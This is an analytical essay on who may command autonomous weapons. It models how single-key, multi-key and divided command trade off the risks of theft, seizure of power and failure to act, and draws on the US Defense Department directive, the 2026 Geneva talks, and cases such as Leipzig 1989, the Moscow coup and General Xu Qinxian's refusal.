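# Who may command autonomous weapons: the risk of theft and the risk of concentrated power

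## Autonomous weapons and the authority to command them

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further action by a person. Drones of this kind killed soldiers in Ukraine in 2024, probably for the first time, and the United States now plans a military command devoted to autonomous warfare. Much of the public argument about these weapons concerns whether a machine can tell a fighter from a civilian, and who is responsible for the mistake when it can't. It also matters who has the power to order the weapons into use, and how many people have it. A ruler who gives an order to an army now depends on thousands of soldiers to carry it out, and autonomous weapons could reduce that number to very few.

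### What counts as autonomous

A common starting point is the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". ("Engage" here means attack.) This includes what the department calls operator-supervised weapons, whose operators can step in and stop an attack, because they carry on unless someone intervenes. The directive explicitly excludes landmines, although they also wait for a target without anyone's help.

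A pilot flies the familiar military drone of the past two decades from a distance and decides on each strike, so if the enemy cuts the radio link, nobody can fire its weapons. Semi-autonomous weapons fall between these drones and autonomous weapons. They attack only the individual targets or specific groups that an operator has picked. A homing missile can be semi-autonomous even if it tracks its target, times its attack and steers itself in. Under the directive, a particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific group, but a model of tank is not. A missile is therefore semi-autonomous if an officer fires it at the column of tanks on the northern road, but autonomous if she sends it to destroy any tank of a certain model it finds in the valley.

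People have argued over the wording of this definition. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted in its review that the 2012 version of the directive used "human operator" where the current one uses only "operator". The change makes little difference, since the glossary defines an operator as a person. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the working document of a UN group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons, defines the weapon as a system of "one or more weapons" and other technology that together can find, choose and attack a target without human intervention. The experts agreed on that definition only provisionally. In July 2026, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) still described a field in which no one can agree on what the term means.

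One of these disagreements, over whether a person authorizes what an autonomous weapon does, bears directly on command. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes lethal autonomous weapons as free of direct human authorization. Ramos, who led a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan, wants a person to keep making the lethal decision in close combat on the ground. *A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026), a monograph for the US Army War College, argues in effect that every weapon is authorized, because people design it, give it a mission and decide when and where to release it. Ramos's position is stronger where the scene changes quickly, because a decision made before launch can't allow for a child who walks into the street afterwards. But Deveraux's description is better for settling who commands the weapon, because a person sent it, however independent it is in flight.

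### Who decides what

Commanding an autonomous force involves several powers, which one person need not hold alone: activating the force; setting its mission, including the area and hours in which it may attack; choosing the targets or, more often, the class of targets; changing the software; and calling off the operation.

The Department of Defense has detailed rules for some of these. Designers must build a weapon so that it completes its attacks within the time and area its commanders intended. If it can't, it must break off or get fresh input from an operator. Deveraux takes this to mean that a weapon out of contact must destroy itself or return to base, but the directive only requires it to end the attack. Operators must also have clear procedures for switching functions off. These procedures don't quite guarantee that a weapon can be recalled, because the department doesn't require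 every autonomous weapon to be operator-supervised, and operators can't switch functions off over a jammed link.

The strictest rules concern the design. Two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development begins. Before a weapon enters service, the vice chairman, one of those under secretaries, and a third under secretary must approve it. If its algorithms or intended targets change substantially, it must go through both reviews again. The deputy secretary can waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need. Certain defensive systems are exempt, such as supervised weapons that shoot down incoming missiles to protect a crewed ship.

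This attention to software makes sense because a person who can alter the code on every drone of a given model may control all of them without appearing in the chain of command, whereas a battalion commander who can launch twenty drones controls only those twenty.

The directive sets no comparable requirement for the decision to use the weapons. Those who authorise, direct or operate them must do so "with appropriate care" and within the law of war, but the directive does not specify their rank or require a second signature. Three senior officials must approve building the weapon, but as far as this document goes, perhaps one officer could release it. Deveraux complains that the word "appropriate" appears nearly two dozen times in the short text without any explanation of what a commander must do.

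His own proposal has four parts, which he calls certification, authority, restrictions and accountability. Operators would train for a formal qualification, as the army's fire observers do. Staffs would work through a checklist before each mission, setting flight paths, the area of attack and how long a weapon may go without human contact. A mishap would lead to an investigation and a report, perhaps to a shared database like the one the department keeps for aviation accidents.

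Deveraux would let the level of command vary with the theatre and the weapon, as it already does for the army's long-range missiles and scatterable mines. A joint task force or a division would control weapons that operate deep in enemy territory, and brigades or even battalions would control the less contentious ones. He warns against reserving the decision for the defense secretary or the most senior commanders, because that would turn "a tactical tool into a strategic weapon" that hardly anyone could use in time.

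This seems sensible as military advice, but it lets many people give the order, and Deveraux's safeguards are meant to prevent attacks on unintended targets. An officer who intends to turn the weapons on his own government would pass the certification course like anyone else.

The Pentagon may be moving the other way, towards centralisation. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that it wants to bring its scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters, the Autonomous Warfare Command. A memo of 30 November 2026 sets 7 January 2027 as the deadline for proposing a commander to the president, and 1 October 2027 as the date for a first working capability. A new command of this type needs legislation, but the memo's two signatories wrote that if Congress does not provide it, the defense secretary "can delegate available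 authorities as necessary". The command's approved mission is mainly to build up and sustain unmanned forces, so its commander will not necessarily order attacks, but the headquarters would have considerable influence over forces that are now divided among many organisations.

### One order, many weapons

Remotely piloted aircraft need roughly one pilot for each machine that is fighting. Autonomy removes that limit. The pilot of a crewed aircraft can assign tasks to several drones flying alongside and leave the flying to their software. A person can also give a task to a lead drone, which relays instructions to the rest of a swarm. Other swarms have no leader, and their machines share sensor data and divide the targets among themselves. The UN experts' phrase "one or more weapons" is broad enough that such a swarm, together with the software that runs it, can count as a single weapon.

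The 2024 attack near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, was a small-scale example of this. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, an opinion piece in favour of a treaty, reports that ten drones came down on a field and killed at least two combatants. People had chosen the area, and AI identified the targets. The Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy described the result, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead".

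Swarms centralise decisions among people, since a single launch decision now replaces ten. Castellanos-Jankiewicz stresses that swarms are decentralised, which makes it hard to trace a death to any one decision, but that applies only to the machines.

His other case is a strike in the Zaporizhzhia region in July 2026, in which a Russian drone with experimental AI killed three civilians. The drone steered itself using a commercially available Nvidia chip and had no link to an operator. Its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station, but it failed to clear a building and exploded near people who were sheltering. Castellanos-Jankiewicz holds that the operators had selected "a target category, not a victim". If they had instead selected those particular tanks in advance, the drone would arguably count as semi-autonomous by the American test, although even then nobody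 could have recalled it. The classification can therefore depend on a programming detail that no outsider sees.

Even activists who want autonomous weapons banned say that armed drones able to strike on their own have appeared only in select instances, not widely, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Most of what follows about large autonomous fleets therefore concerns forces that no country is yet known to have used.

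### The talks in Geneva

International rules are not close either. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 member states, has been the main forum for more than ten years. It works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. At its review conference in Geneva in November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on a binding agreement. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported such talks or were open to them. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia maintained that the existing laws of war already cover the technology.

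*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives a partisan but precise account of how the wording changed. Løvold writes for an advocacy group that wants a treaty. At around two in the morning on Saturday 21 November, the draft still had states "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions had gone. The conference adopted a mandate for the expert group to draft an instrument during 2027 and 2028, leaving the instrument's legal force open until the drafting is done. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, allowed that the glass might be half empty but called the result a significant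 achievement.

Even the treaty that the seven states wanted would probably not have settled who may command autonomous weapons. The dispute in Geneva is over how much control a human must keep over the weapon, so a fleet that obeyed one man completely could satisfy a strict rule of human control.

### Theft, seizure of power and failure to act

A country might have a thousand armed autonomous drones and a law that lets the defence minister and the chief of staff order them into action.

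*Command authority* is the recognised right to order a force to act, as distinct from the technical ability to make it act. In ordinary armies, different people hold the two. Ramos recalls a firefight in 2009 in which he had the authority to order fire and his men had the guns. They hit the wrong position and wounded two Rangers, and he told his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his. In the imaginary country, an engineer who runs the control server might be able to launch the drones without having any right to do so.

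A *keyholder* is a person whose approval, either alone or combined with other people's, the designers built the weapons to accept. For example, a minister is a keyholder if the drones check for her digital signature before they take off.

*Theft*, or hijacking, occurs when someone without authority gains control of autonomous weapons, whether through stolen credentials, coercion, an insider or a breached system. It would be theft if a foreign intelligence service copied a minister's credentials and launched the weapons. It would also be theft if a dismissed minister commanded them with a login that nobody had cancelled.

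*Seizure of power* is the use of autonomous weapons by people with authority over them to escape legal limits or overthrow the government. For example, a minister who is still in office could use her own valid signature to order drones to surround parliament on the day it is due to dismiss her, and security software would find nothing wrong with the order.

*Failure to act* means that a lawful order produces no action because approvals, codes or communications are missing. For example, the drones would stay on the ground if an enemy invaded while the minister was on an aeroplane and the chief of staff's line was jammed.

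Protecting against one of these risks can make another worse. A government afraid of theft will want few keyholders, each closely guarded, much as nuclear states guard their launch codes, because each additional person who can give the order may make the force easier to steal. A citizen afraid of the government may want more keyholders, because a small group may have no one to restrain it. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, raises this worry when he warns about too few "fingers on the button". A general who expects a surprise attack will want someone to be able to authorize force at any hour, almost regardless of who it is.

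## What "more people in command" can mean, and what each meaning does to the risks

The government that wants few keyholders and the citizen who wants many may have different arrangements in mind. Suppose the imaginary country puts five people, rather than two, in command of its thousand drones. The law might let any one of the five launch the whole fleet, require three of them to agree, or give each of them sole command of two hundred drones.

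Under a *single-approval rule*, any one of several keyholders can order the force to act. Under *joint approval*, at least k of the n keyholders must agree before it acts, for example three of five. Under *divided command*, each keyholder commands only part of the force, as officers do in an army.

The trade-off between theft and seizure of power depends on the rule. Under single approval, extra keyholders make theft more likely but don't make a seizure of power less likely. Joint approval can reduce both risks, but it may leave the country unable to act. Divided command makes small thefts more common but the theft of all the weapons much rarer.

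### When any keyholder can act alone

Under a single-approval rule, each keyholder can launch the whole fleet alone, and no other keyholder can block the launch. The drones stay on the ground only if all n keyholders refuse to launch them.

Let p be the probability that, in a given year, a thief gains control of a particular keyholder's approval. Assume for now that p is the same for everyone and that the keyholders are independent, meaning that a success against one doesn't change the odds against the others. The thief fails against one keyholder with probability 1 − p, and against all n of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability of theft is therefore

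1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 1%, the chance of theft is 1% with a lone keyholder, 9.6% if any of 10 people can launch the fleet, and 63% if any of 100 can. The 1% is invented, like the other inputs below, so the figures show how the rules differ but don't estimate the danger to any real force.

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared this kind of redundancy to adding engines to an aircraft. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* retells and simulates his argument. An aircraft with four engines instead of two is less likely to lose them all, but more likely to have one catch fire, and a fire can bring it down however well the other three are running. Extra keyholders similarly make a failure to act less likely. If each of ten can be reached 90% of the time, the chance that none can be reached when the country needs one is 1 in 10 billion. But any one of the ten could also cause a disaster,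 however reliable the other nine are.

Letting more people command the weapons alone raises the risk of theft without giving citizens any benefit. A minister who plans to surround parliament needs nobody's consent, whether she is the only keyholder or one of ten, and with ten keyholders the country has ten people in that position. If each of n keyholders would independently attempt a seizure of power with probability q, the chance that at least one attempts it is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, which rises with n, as the risk of theft does. The others might deter her, since any of them could order the same drones against her, but that gives an advantage to whoever moves first.

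More keyholders also mean more mistakes, even if everyone is honest. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group of people who all want what is best for everyone and can each take some step alone. Each person estimates the step's value, with a random error, and takes the step if the estimate is positive, so the most optimistic person decides for the whole group. Suppose a launch would do harm as large as the typical error (one standard deviation) in the keyholders' estimates. Each keyholder then has about a 16% chance of believing that the launch would do good. With four keyholders, the chance that at least one launches is about half.

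Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position should hold back unless acting looks much better than not acting, and that they should set the bar higher when more people could also act. This is good advice for conscientious keyholders, but it would not stop a thief or a plotter.

### Requiring several people to agree

Under joint approval, any k of n people can launch weapons together, and no single person can do so if k is at least two. Blocking an order takes n − k + 1 people, because if that many refuse, only k − 1 are left to approve it. Blocking an order therefore takes three people under a three-of-five rule, but only one under a five-of-five rule.

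A thief must now gain control of at least k keyholders. Take any particular group of j keyholders. The chance that the thief controls all of them and none of the others is pʲ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ. There are C(n, j) such groups, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j people from n. The probability of theft is the sum of

C(n, j) pʲ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ

over every j from k up to n. For three of five with p = 1%, there are ten possible groups of exactly three, and each contributes 0.01³ × 0.99². That comes to 0.0000098. The cases in which the thief controls four or all five add almost nothing, so the chance of theft is about 1 in 100,000, roughly a thousandth of the risk with a lone keyholder.

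*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) uses the same formula to study committees that choose between good and bad projects. It shows that raising k in a committee of fixed size makes approval of any project, good or bad, less likely, while adding members without changing k makes approval more likely. A government could easily overlook the second effect. If it still requires three signatures but increases the number of people entitled to sign from five to ten, the risk of theft rises from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 8,800. With a hundred people entitled to sign, the risk reaches 7.9%, which is higher than with one keyholder.

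Joint approval is less reliable than a lone keyholder when it must be unanimous, but it can be more reliable when only a majority is needed, despite its reputation for being slow and fragile. Suppose again that each keyholder can be reached 90% of the time, independently of the rest. A lone keyholder can then act 90% of the time. A five-of-five rule can be met only 59% of the time (0.9⁵), but a three-of-five rule can be met 99.1% of the time.

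| Rule | Chance of theft | Chance of reaching enough keyholders | Fewest people who can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| One keyholder | 1% | 90% | 1 |
| Any of 10 | 9.6% | almost 100% | 10 |
| Any of 100 | 63% | almost 100% | 100 |
| 3 of 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 99.1% | 3 |
| 5 of 5 | 1 in 10 billion | 59% | 1 |

On these assumptions, requiring three of five keyholders is safer against theft than relying on one, and it also makes the country more likely to be able to act. With a single keyholder, a thief needs to compromise only one person, and the country cannot act if that person is unavailable.

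The 99.1% figure is somewhat too high, because keyholders who are reached may not agree. If each keyholder, once reached, approves a proper order 90% of the time, there is an 81% chance of reaching her and getting her approval. An order that needs three of five approvals then succeeds 95% of the time, compared with 81% for a single keyholder and only 35% when all five must approve. The formula also leaves out the time agreement takes. If it takes an hour to reach three ministers, they cannot approve a defense against missiles that arrive in ten minutes.

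An enemy might prefer to keep the fleet on the ground rather than steal it. Under a five-of-five rule, he needs to kidnap or bribe only one keyholder, and with p = 1% his chance of success is 4.9%. Under three of five he needs three, as many as a thief does. The same problem can arise when every member is honest. Bostrom and colleagues describe groups that fail to do something worthwhile because their most pessimistic member can veto it, and give the vetoes of the UN Security Council's permanent members as an example. A country can also end up requiring unanimity without anybody choosing it. If an order has to pass through five offices and each can stop it, the country has a five-of-five rule in practice.

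Sah and Stiglitz find that k should be a simple majority when members are equally likely to err in either direction and a project picked at random would, on average, neither gain nor lose. The more harm bad projects do compared with the good that good ones bring, the higher k should be. This suggests a high k for sending armed drones into the capital, which is hardly ever right and could end the constitution, and a low k for shooting down incoming missiles, which is usually right and must be done quickly. Their model assumes that members share the same aims and differ only in judgement, so it can help in choosing a k that guards against honest mistakes, but not one that would stop a conspiracy.

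### Giving each person a part

Now suppose a hundred officers each command ten of the thousand drones, or 1% of the fleet. Any officer can launch his own ten. The others can't veto the launch, although they can send their drones to stop him. No officer can ground more than 1% of the fleet by refusing.

If a thief has a 1% chance each year of gaining control of each officer, then on average he takes 1% of the fleet a year (100 officers, times a 1% chance, times a 1% share). The average is the same with a lone commander, who would give him all thousand drones one year in a hundred. With a hundred officers, the thief has a 63% chance of taking at least some drones, the same as under a single-approval rule with a hundred keyholders, but when he succeeds he usually gets only ten, twenty or thirty. Even ten are dangerous, since that many came down on the field near Bakhmut and a crowded street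 would be an easier target, but they are unlikely to defeat the other 990.

How much safer this is depends on the *decisive share*, the part of the force that is enough to overpower the rest or seize the state. In *Single points of failure in military AI command*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Torges (2026) argues that the danger depends on how few "nodes" (people or machines that pass on or carry out orders) control a decisive share. By default, he writes, that number falls with every person a military removes from the chain of command.

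If the decisive share is a fifth of the fleet, the thief needs at least 20 of the 100 officers. Under the assumptions so far, the formula for joint approval, with k = 20 and n = 100, gives a chance of about 1 in 40 billion billion. In effect, divided command requires twenty people to agree to a takeover of the state with drones, but only one to agree to an attack on a village.

Nobody can know the decisive share in advance, and the result depends heavily on it. The chance is about 1 in 13 million if a tenth of the fleet is enough, and about 1 in 290 if a twentieth is. Location also matters, since fifty drones near parliament could be more useful to a plotter than five hundred on a distant border. A country that wanted the protection of divided command would have to look at which officers, and how many, hold the drones in and around the capital.

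Dividing command reduces the risk of theft only when each commander holds less than the decisive share. Suppose that share is a fifth of the drones. If five commanders hold 200 drones each, a thief needs only one commander's drones, and the chance of getting them is 4.9%, which is higher than with a single commander. If ten commanders hold 100 each, the thief needs the drones of two commanders, and the chance drops to 0.43%.

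Bunn (2004) makes the same point about guards at nuclear plants in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*. If five guards face three attackers and one guard is secretly helping them, the defenders are in serious trouble. With twenty guards, one traitor should make little difference, even though a larger force is more likely to include one.

The same holds for someone with lawful authority who wants to seize power. A colonel with ten drones can misuse them but can't overthrow the government with them, and a plotter who needs a fifth of the fleet has to win over twenty officers. As for failure to act, if each officer can be reached 90% of the time, about nine-tenths of the fleet is available on average. All hundred can be reached at once only about one time in 38,000, so war plans shouldn't require every drone.

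### When keyholders fail together

All of these very small numbers are correct only if the compromises are independent. The chance that a thief controls three particular keyholders is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 only if controlling one doesn't make it easier to control the next. A *common cause* is one event or flaw that compromises several keyholders or weapons at once. For example, the keyholders might all approve orders on the same model of phone, or the drones might all check signatures with the same faulty code.

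Suppose that a common cause gives the thief everything with probability c, and that otherwise the keyholders are independent as before. If B is the probability of theft from the earlier formulas, the total is now

c + (1 − c)B

Since B can't be negative, the total can't fall below c, however many people must approve. If c is 0.5%, a three-of-five rule has a theft risk of about 0.501%, which is about 500 times the earlier figure. Requiring all five people to approve, or all fifty in a group of fifty, gives 0.5%. With a lone keyholder, the risk is 1.5%, because the thief can either exploit the common flaw or target her personally. Joint approval still helps, but it cuts the risk to a third, compared with a thousandth under independence.

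Divided command suffers even more. Stealing even a fifth of the fleet was practically impossible with a hundred independent officers, but now a thief gets the whole fleet with probability 0.5%. An engineer who can update the software on every drone has the same effect. If a thief has a 1% chance of gaining control of her, then c is at least 1%, even with a hundred officers commanding ten drones each.

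After the first few signatures, adding more is a poor use of effort. Moving from two of three to three of five lowers the risk from 0.53% to 0.50%, whereas halving c lowers it to about 0.25%. It also helps to limit how many keyholders one flaw can affect. If only two of the five use the flawed phone, a thief who exploits it still needs an approval from one of the other three, and the total risk falls to about 1 in 6,300. A five-person group needs at least three types of phone to keep any one type from supplying all three approvals.

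Different equipment isn't necessarily independent, however. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) makes this point about AI agents, which matter here if keyholders rely on AI for advice or if software holds some of the keys. The framework cites an evaluation of more than 350 language models in which two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. This suggests that a second model is not a completely independent check, though it doesn't show how often both are wrong together, which is what matters for a yes-or-no approval. The framework also warns that agents tend to shift towards what the others seem to think, so a vote after a discussion may contain fewer independent judgements than voters.

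A single cause can also make everyone unreachable at once. If an enemy can jam the whole network, the 99.1% chance of reaching three of five commanders and the near certainty of reaching any one of ten no longer hold.

The value of p may also change as the number of keyholders grows. Bunn notes that pressure to hire guards quickly can lead to weaker background checks and shorter training. In Ghaffarzadegan's simulation, managers respond to a security gap by recruiting more guards, but their capacity to supervise doesn't grow, so infiltrators get in more easily. Security improves at first, then declines before reaching the level the managers wanted. Because the model's equations rest on Sagan's hypotheses rather than data from real facilities, it shows that this could happen but not how often it does. Bunn wrote in 2004 that there was no public data on how strong such effects are. Even a modest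 change in p can matter a great deal under joint approval. If three of five keyholders must approve and p doubles from 1% to 2%, theft becomes nearly eight times as likely, because its probability is roughly proportional to p cubed.

### Collusion

The formula for theft can also describe a plot among the keyholders themselves. Let q be the probability that a given keyholder would join an unlawful seizure of power, and suppose it is 10%. The chance that enough keyholders are willing to carry out the seizure is then 10% with a lone keyholder, 41% if any of five can act alone, and 0.86% if three of five must agree. On these numbers, requiring three of five to agree makes a seizure of power about twelve times less likely than having a lone keyholder, and almost fifty times less likely than letting any of the five act alone.

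The 0.86% probably deserves little weight when the keyholders are cabinet ministers, because it assumes that they decide independently. Ministers talk to each other, and a prime minister usually chooses them. Suppose that the head of government is one of the five keyholders and has a 10% chance of wanting to seize power. He appointed the other four, and each has a 50% chance of following him. He needs two of them, and the chance that at least two agree is 11 in 16, or 69%. The chance of a seizure led by him is then 6.9%, eight times the 0.86%. If each colleague has a 90% chance of following him, it is almost 10%, nearly the same as if he held the only key.

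Persuasion can have this effect even among people who weren't picked for loyalty. *Consensus building* (2007), a paper in economic theory, studies how the sponsor of a proposal can win over a group whose members don't know whether it would benefit them. The sponsor chooses which members to show the evidence to, and in what order. If one member studies the evidence and approves, another with similar interests may take that as a good sign and approve without studying it, which the paper calls a persuasion cascade.

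Suppose the law requires two members to approve a plan. Each thinks there's a 40% chance that she would benefit, and since she would lose as much from a bad plan as she would gain from a good one, she would refuse to approve it without studying it. If their interests were unrelated, both would have to study the plan, and the chance that both would like it is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. But if their interests are close, the chance that both would benefit might be 32%. Once the first member has studied the plan and approved it, the second can work out that her own chance of benefiting is now 0.32 ÷ 0.40, or 80%, so she signs without studying it. The sponsor then gets both signatures whenever the first member likes the plan, which is 40% of the time.

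The paper proves more generally that, when everyone must agree, the sponsor does better if the members' interests are more alike, as long as each member is still as likely as before to benefit. It also finds that adding people with a veto can make approval easier, even if every member starts out reluctant. This is presumably because the others may trust the newcomer's judgement. The model leaves out bribes and threats, which a real plotter could use.

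Coercion can defeat a two-person rule without persuading either person. Bunn and Sagan, in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, recount the 2004 robbery of the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland. Two managers had to work together to open the vault, so the thieves took both managers' families hostage and left with £26 million. They also cite a database in which conspiracies of insiders made up about 10% of the crimes. That figure doesn't give us q, because the database counts plots that went ahead and not the colleagues who refused to take part. Still, it's hard to reconcile with a survey they mention, in which none of the nuclear security experts rated a group of insiders as a highly credible threat.

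A plotter who needs accomplices, however, has to ask for help, and someone he asks may report him. Suppose the head of government whose four colleagues would each follow him with a probability of one half must approach them one at a time, and the first refusal exposes the plot. He then needs two acceptances in a row, so his chance of getting them is 25% instead of 69%, and the overall risk falls from 6.9% to 2.5%. That is still about three times the risk with five independent keyholders, but a quarter of the risk with one ruler. How much a second and third signature reduce the risk therefore depends heavily on who appoints the other keyholders, and on whether a keyholder who refuses can safely tell anyone.

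## Why rulers have needed the consent of soldiers

A minister who wants to surround parliament with soldiers instead of drones needs several thousand people to obey the order. They may refuse, as a keyholder can under joint approval, though no law gives them a veto. Such refusals helped bring down the East German government in 1989 and defeat a coup in Moscow in 1991, but a general's refusal in Beijing changed almost nothing.

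### Whom a ruler has to please

In his 1741 essay *Of the First Principles of Government*, the philosopher David Hume asked why the many let the few govern them so easily. He argued that government depends on opinion, since force is always on the side of the governed. By opinion he meant mainly people's belief that the government serves their interests and has a right to rule. Hume thought even despots needed it. A Roman emperor might drive his unarmed subjects "like brute beasts", but he had to lead his guards "like men, by their opinion".

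Hume's essay also explains how guards might obey a man they all detest. A tyrant can overpower only a few people by his own strength, so the rest of his power must depend on what people think of him "or on the presumed opinion of others". If each guard believes that the other guards are loyal, each has reason to obey, even if none of them is loyal. A ruler therefore needs his guards' obedience, but can sometimes get it without their approval.

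In *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues developed a theory of whom a ruler must please. The *selectorate* is everyone who has some say in choosing the ruler, and the *winning coalition* is the part of the selectorate whose support he needs to stay in power. In a democracy the selectorate is the electorate, and the coalition may be around half of it. A dictator's coalition may be a few hundred officers, officials and relatives. A ruler can win his coalition's support with private rewards, such as salaries and contracts, or with public goods that everyone enjoys, such as safe streets. Private rewards are cheaper when the coalition is small.

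Suppose a dictator has $100 million a year for private rewards, a selectorate of 100,000 people and a coalition of 1,000. Each member of the coalition gets $100,000. If one of them helps a rival into power, and the rival picks his own coalition at random from the selectorate, the defector has a 1% chance of a place in it, which is worth $1,000 on average. Now suppose the coalition needs 50,000 members. Each gets only $2,000, and a defector has a 50% chance of a place in the rival's coalition, so his average reward is again $1,000. A defector therefore loses an average of $99,000 a year if the coalition is small and $1,000 if it is large.

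A ruler can therefore need people without being at their mercy. If a dictator needs 1,000 officers and can choose them from 100,000 candidates, each officer knows he could easily lose his place. The assumption of random choice is unrealistic for soldiers, since any rival would want the general whose tanks are near the palace. The theory also doesn't fit conscripts who have no say in who governs very well. But almost any dictator's coalition must include the officers who control a decisive share of the army, and the ruler's ability to replace them one at a time matters a great deal.

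### Why soldiers wait for one another

An army can carry out an order even if most of its soldiers refuse, because the ruler may need only some of them. It works somewhat like a joint-approval rule in which k of n people must agree, with n very large and k much smaller. Suppose a ruler has 10,000 soldiers near the capital and needs 2,000 of them to clear a square. Blocking him takes 8,001 refusals. If each soldier refuses with a probability of 70%, independently of the others, about 3,000 will obey, and the chance that fewer than 2,000 do is practically zero.

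Soldiers can block an order only if enough of them refuse at the same time. Soldiers who come from the same towns, hear the same news and face the same crowd may all become unwilling to shoot on the same afternoon, so here a common cause helps the citizens rather than a thief.

Soldiers also watch each other. A private who alone refuses to clear a square of protesters goes to prison, and his comrades clear it anyway. If most of his division refuses with him, he probably goes home, perhaps as a hero. So each soldier tries to work out what the others will do.

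The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 that one person can determine whether a riot spreads, and the same reasoning applies to a company of 100 soldiers who are given an order. In one such company, one soldier will refuse whatever happens, another will refuse once one person has, a third once two have, and so on up to a soldier who will refuse only when the other 99 have. Each refusal sets off the next until nobody is obeying. If the soldier who was waiting for one refusal is replaced by one who is waiting for two, only the first soldier refuses. The two companies feel almost exactly the same about the order, so their commander could not tell them apart by surveying morale.

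Singh's *Seizing Power* draws on a dataset of 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with participants. About half of all coups fail. According to the War on the Rocks review of the book, Singh treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each officer mainly wants to end up on the same side as everyone else, rather than as a battle, which the stronger side wins, or a sort of violent election.

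A plotter therefore does best to convince officers that the army has already changed sides. Singh calls this "making a fact", according to a review in Australian Outlook, which adds that coups succeed more often when their leaders hold higher rank. A chief of staff can call a meeting or send a message to every base without arousing suspicion, while a sergeant has to start by capturing a radio station. Capturing it helps because every officer who hears the broadcast knows that the others have heard it too.

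A ruler who orders a crackdown faces the same problem. His soldiers will obey if they expect each other to, and his opponents will try to make them doubt it.

### Leipzig and Moscow

On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched around the ring road in Leipzig, then in East Germany, to demand reform. The authorities had assembled about 8,000 police, soldiers and factory militiamen, and local hospitals had prepared for casualties. Some militiamen had refused to turn out. The conductor Kurt Masur and five other citizens, three of them local Communist Party secretaries, appealed for calm over the city's loudspeakers.

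Helmut Hackenberg, the acting head of the district party, telephoned Egon Krenz in Berlin for instructions. Krenz promised to call back. The crowd kept coming, and Hackenberg and the police chief told their men to act only in self-defence. By the time Krenz called back and agreed, the march had passed. Erich Honecker, who had ruled East Germany for 18 years, lost his post nine days later, and the Berlin Wall opened on 9 November.

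Nobody in Leipzig is known to have received a clear order to fire, so nobody can say how many would have disobeyed one, although people often tell this as the story of an army that wouldn't fire on its own citizens. Officials on the spot had an unreliable force, an enormous crowd and no instructions, and they decided not to test whether the force would obey. The Soviet troops stationed in East Germany, who had crushed an uprising there in 1953, stayed in their barracks.

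In Moscow the refusals were more explicit. On 19 August 1991 a committee that included the Soviet vice president, the defence minister and the head of the KGB, the secret police, announced that President Mikhail Gorbachev was ill and that it had taken over. They had in fact confined him to his holiday home in Crimea. This was a seizure of power in the strict sense, because its leaders had lawful authority over the troops and tanks they sent into the capital.

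The committee failed to arrest Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, who climbed onto a tank outside the Russian parliament and denounced the coup. State television showed this on that evening's news. Major Sergei Yevdokimov, who commanded a tank battalion, moved some of his tanks to the defenders' side. The committee planned to storm the parliament on the night of 20 August, but officers of Alpha, the KGB's assault unit, refused to take part, and General Pavel Grachev, who commanded the paratroopers, kept in touch with both sides. Three civilians died in a clash with armoured vehicles nearby. On 21 August Dmitry Yazov, the defence minister, withdrew the troops, and the coup collapsed.

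The plotters had far more soldiers than they needed. They lost because they never made their success look inevitable, and by the second night each commander had good reason to doubt that the others would attack. A few officers acted on principle, but Grachev's behaviour is at least as informative. He waited to see who would win, and a general who does that can be as useless to a plotter as one who objects.

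### The general who could be replaced

In May 1989, five months before the march in Leipzig, students were occupying Tiananmen Square in Beijing, and China's leaders decided to impose martial law. Major General Xu Qinxian commanded the 38th Group Army, an elite force based in the province next to the capital. On 18 May he left the hospital where he was recovering from kidney stones to receive his orders, which were to send 15,000 troops and 200 to 300 armoured vehicles into Beijing.

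A six-hour video of Xu's secret court-martial appeared online in late 2025, and Human Rights in China's *The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order* (2025) gives the proceedings in English. Xu told the judges he had called the protests a political matter and had asked how soldiers could carry out the task when good and bad people were mixed in the crowd. He admitted warning that the task could make a person "a sinner of history". When his superiors said the order should go through him as commander, he replied, "Superiors can appoint me, and they can also dismiss me."

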